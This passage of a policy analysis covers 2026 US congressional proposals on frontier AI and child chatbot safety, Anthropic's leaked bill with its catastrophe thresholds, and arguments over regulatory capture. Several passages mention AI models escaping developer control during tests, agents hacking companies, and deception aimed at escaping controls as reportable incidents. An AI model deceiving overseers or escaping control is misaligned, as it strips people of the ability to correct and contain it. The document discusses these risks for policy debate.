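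The largest change from the summer was that none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the July bill, had praised it for replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform standards, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had not joined the revised version, although she said they were still talking. Overriding state law, known as pre-emption, had been the July bill's main appeal to Republicans who disliked state regulation, so dropping it may have made his support harder to keep. But Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, had called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

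### One senator, two subjects

Schiff addressed both kinds of danger, but in separate bills. On 23 June, before the September warnings, he and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced S. 4855, the SAFE KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require companies to build protections and parental settings into chatbots, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). In *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks* (Office of Sen. John Curtis), Curtis said parents needed to know that AI tools were not encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence or exploiting children's personal information.

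In December, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which a release from his office, carried by Targeted News Service, described as oversight of the "most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The children's bill had a Republican partner from the start, but of the three frontier proposals, only the SAFE AI Act had Republican support. Because the bills were separate, Curtis could back chatbot rules without endorsing a licensing system for frontier models.

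One senator's record is not enough to show whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to everyday harm. Schiff introduced his children's bill before extinction dominated the news, so his record shows that he could work on both issues over six months, but not what he would have done for children if extinction had received less coverage that autumn. The two bills would also address different failures, since a parental setting that limits how long a child talks to a chatbot does nothing about a model that escapes during a test.

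### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill showed how much depends on the definition of a catastrophe. The company had been circulating the draft among members of Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

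Anthropic's draft used the same figures as California's SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Many safety advocates had welcomed those two measures, but they objected to how the draft used the figures. SB 53 uses them to identify the dangers a developer must plan for and report on, whereas the draft used them to restrict when the government could stop a model.

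The hypothetical cases below show how the reported test would work.

| Case | Enough harm? | Listed cause? | Could the government try to block the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot is about to give 200 patients dangerous doses | Yes | No | No |
| An agent is about to hack a company and cause $20 million in damage | No | Yes | No |
| A model escapes a test, with no sign of a larger attack | No | Yes | No |
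| A model is about to help someone release a deadly pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a court agrees that the risk is imminent |

The first case is the kind of near-term harm that a catastrophe-only definition excludes, however many people it affects. The second and third are closer to the summer's incidents, which had made catastrophic risk credible to many people in Washington. Yet an intrusion of that size could fall below the draft's threshold.

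Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) made the rule sound even cruder by reporting critics' complaint that it let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts". The test concerned the risk of a disaster, so the government would not have had to wait for 51 casualties. But it would have had to show that the disaster was imminent, which may be impossible for a model whose behaviour nobody fully understands.

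If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, or 20 times the threshold. A judge might still find that nothing was imminent, because the accident would probably never happen and nobody could say when it might. The July FRONTIER Act defined catastrophic risk with the words "foreseeable and material", which fit a small chance of an enormous disaster much better.

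The procedure made blocking a model even harder. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or to the independent evaluators' findings. The court would have to consider how an order might hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

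The draft would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place, but overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and prevented states from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Child-safety groups could therefore have kept the state laws they supported while their partners from the September letter lost theirs. This was a version of the bargain that might divide the coalition, but many people worried about catastrophe found the federal protection it offered in return too weak.

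Anthropic had reasons to want a clear limit, since a government with an open-ended power to block models could use it against a company it disliked. Hashim writes that a capricious administration had already targeted Anthropic. He also praises the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

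A better arrangement would use different thresholds for different decisions. The July FRONTIER Act partly did this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, notes that developers would have had to report stolen model weights, deception aimed at escaping controls, and loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. It criticizes the bill for still letting the government act only on large events. Car regulation goes further, since Tesla's 2022 recall of cars that rolled through stop signs did not require anyone to predict 50 casualties.

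### Parents and the end of the world

The two concerns also appeared together in news coverage, most directly in stories about parents. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report published on 28 September, opens with Molly Kinder seeing apocalyptic warnings about AI on social media as she walked home from dropping her children at elementary school. The full headline is about whether AI could "end humanity before their kids grow up".

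A year earlier, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia had told senators how chatbots had harmed their sons. Kinder's reported fear is also a parent's fear for a child, which makes extinction easier to imagine as a personal loss. But that fear is about a future disaster, while Raine and Garcia described deaths that had already happened. A parent can take a chatbot off a child's phone but has no comparable way to protect the child from a frontier model somewhere else.

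This link differs from the sequence that Engagious tested on its focus groups because the child figures in both the everyday harm and the catastrophe. If advocates used it, it might hold the attention of people who care about children and find talk of extinction abstract, or it might strike them as manipulative. A news report about parents who are already frightened cannot show which reaction is more common, or whether frightened parents want different laws.

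Other coverage linked the subjects more loosely. Law360 covered Trahan's liability proposal and Cantwell's catastrophic-risk framework in one story because Democrats released them on the same day, and its headline called both plans to deal with "AI harms". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The word "panic" may have helped readers understand the sudden urgency, but it also suggests legislators were reacting more to fear than to evidence.

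The dispute over Anthropic's draft also reached conservative readers. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, asked how many likely casualties make an AI model count as a catastrophic danger. Lawyers need a number if a rule is to cover only some dangers. But to someone who thinks of AI as they would a car or a medicine, that number can look like permission to hurt up to 50 people.

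### The case against the bills

Some opponents disliked federal regulation in general. In mid-September, Donald Trump still opposed it and Congress was far from consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Other opponents feared that strict rules would burden start-ups or slow American companies while foreign rivals continued. These objections apply most strongly to the MONITOR Act, because it would make companies wait for permission to release finished models.

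David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a different charge, calling a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by supporting rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow. In November, Amodei had proposed outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training.

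There is some evidence that companies' ideas reached the bills. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies wanted regulation, and called independent monitors inside those companies one of the most promising suggestions. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside them. Anthropic had also been lobbying with a complete draft of its own, which is far more useful to a congressional office than a general request for safety.

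However, influence alone does not prove capture. The July FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heavier duties on the developers that spent the most, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Most small companies would have been exempt from these duties. The charge of capture is more plausible against the MONITOR Act than against reporting rules, because a licence could help established developers if officials approved their models quickly and made newcomers wait.

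Safety advocates accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite kind of self-interest, because they thought its draft protected the company by making regulation too weak. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and accept payment from the laboratory they were examining, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Sacks and Bullock could both be right that Anthropic was self-interested, but Sacks's argument supports fewer rules, while Bullock's supports rules that companies have less power to design.

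The September coalition partly answers Sacks. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen have long histories of criticising large companies, and their first demand was that AI companies should not write the safety standards. Their support makes it harder to explain the whole campaign as a plan by leading laboratories to keep out competitors, though industry could still influence a final bill.

### No vote yet

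Despite the urgency, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committees during the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Stanciuc reported that the Senate had no timetable for Kennedy's kill-switch bill, Hawley's safety bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

As of early December, none of the three major frontier proposals was law. The July FRONTIER Act was still pending in two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Schiff had just introduced the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft on which Beyer was still asking for comments. Any of these that members have introduced will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first, as will the 2025 bills. S. 4855 faces the same deadline and had apparently not passed either. Neither a frontier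 bill nor the children's bill had received a floor vote, so there was no sign that Congress had voted on a frontier bill instead of the children's bill.

Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help the frontier bills' sponsors get hearings, but Trump could veto any bill that passes. His administration has begun to act without a new law. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. They report that the SI Force, a White House group, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An informal demand can take effect faster than a statute, but a president can drop it just as fast, and it gives the public no right to sue.

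Even if the strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, passed quickly, most of its protections would be delayed. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, that would be September 2028.
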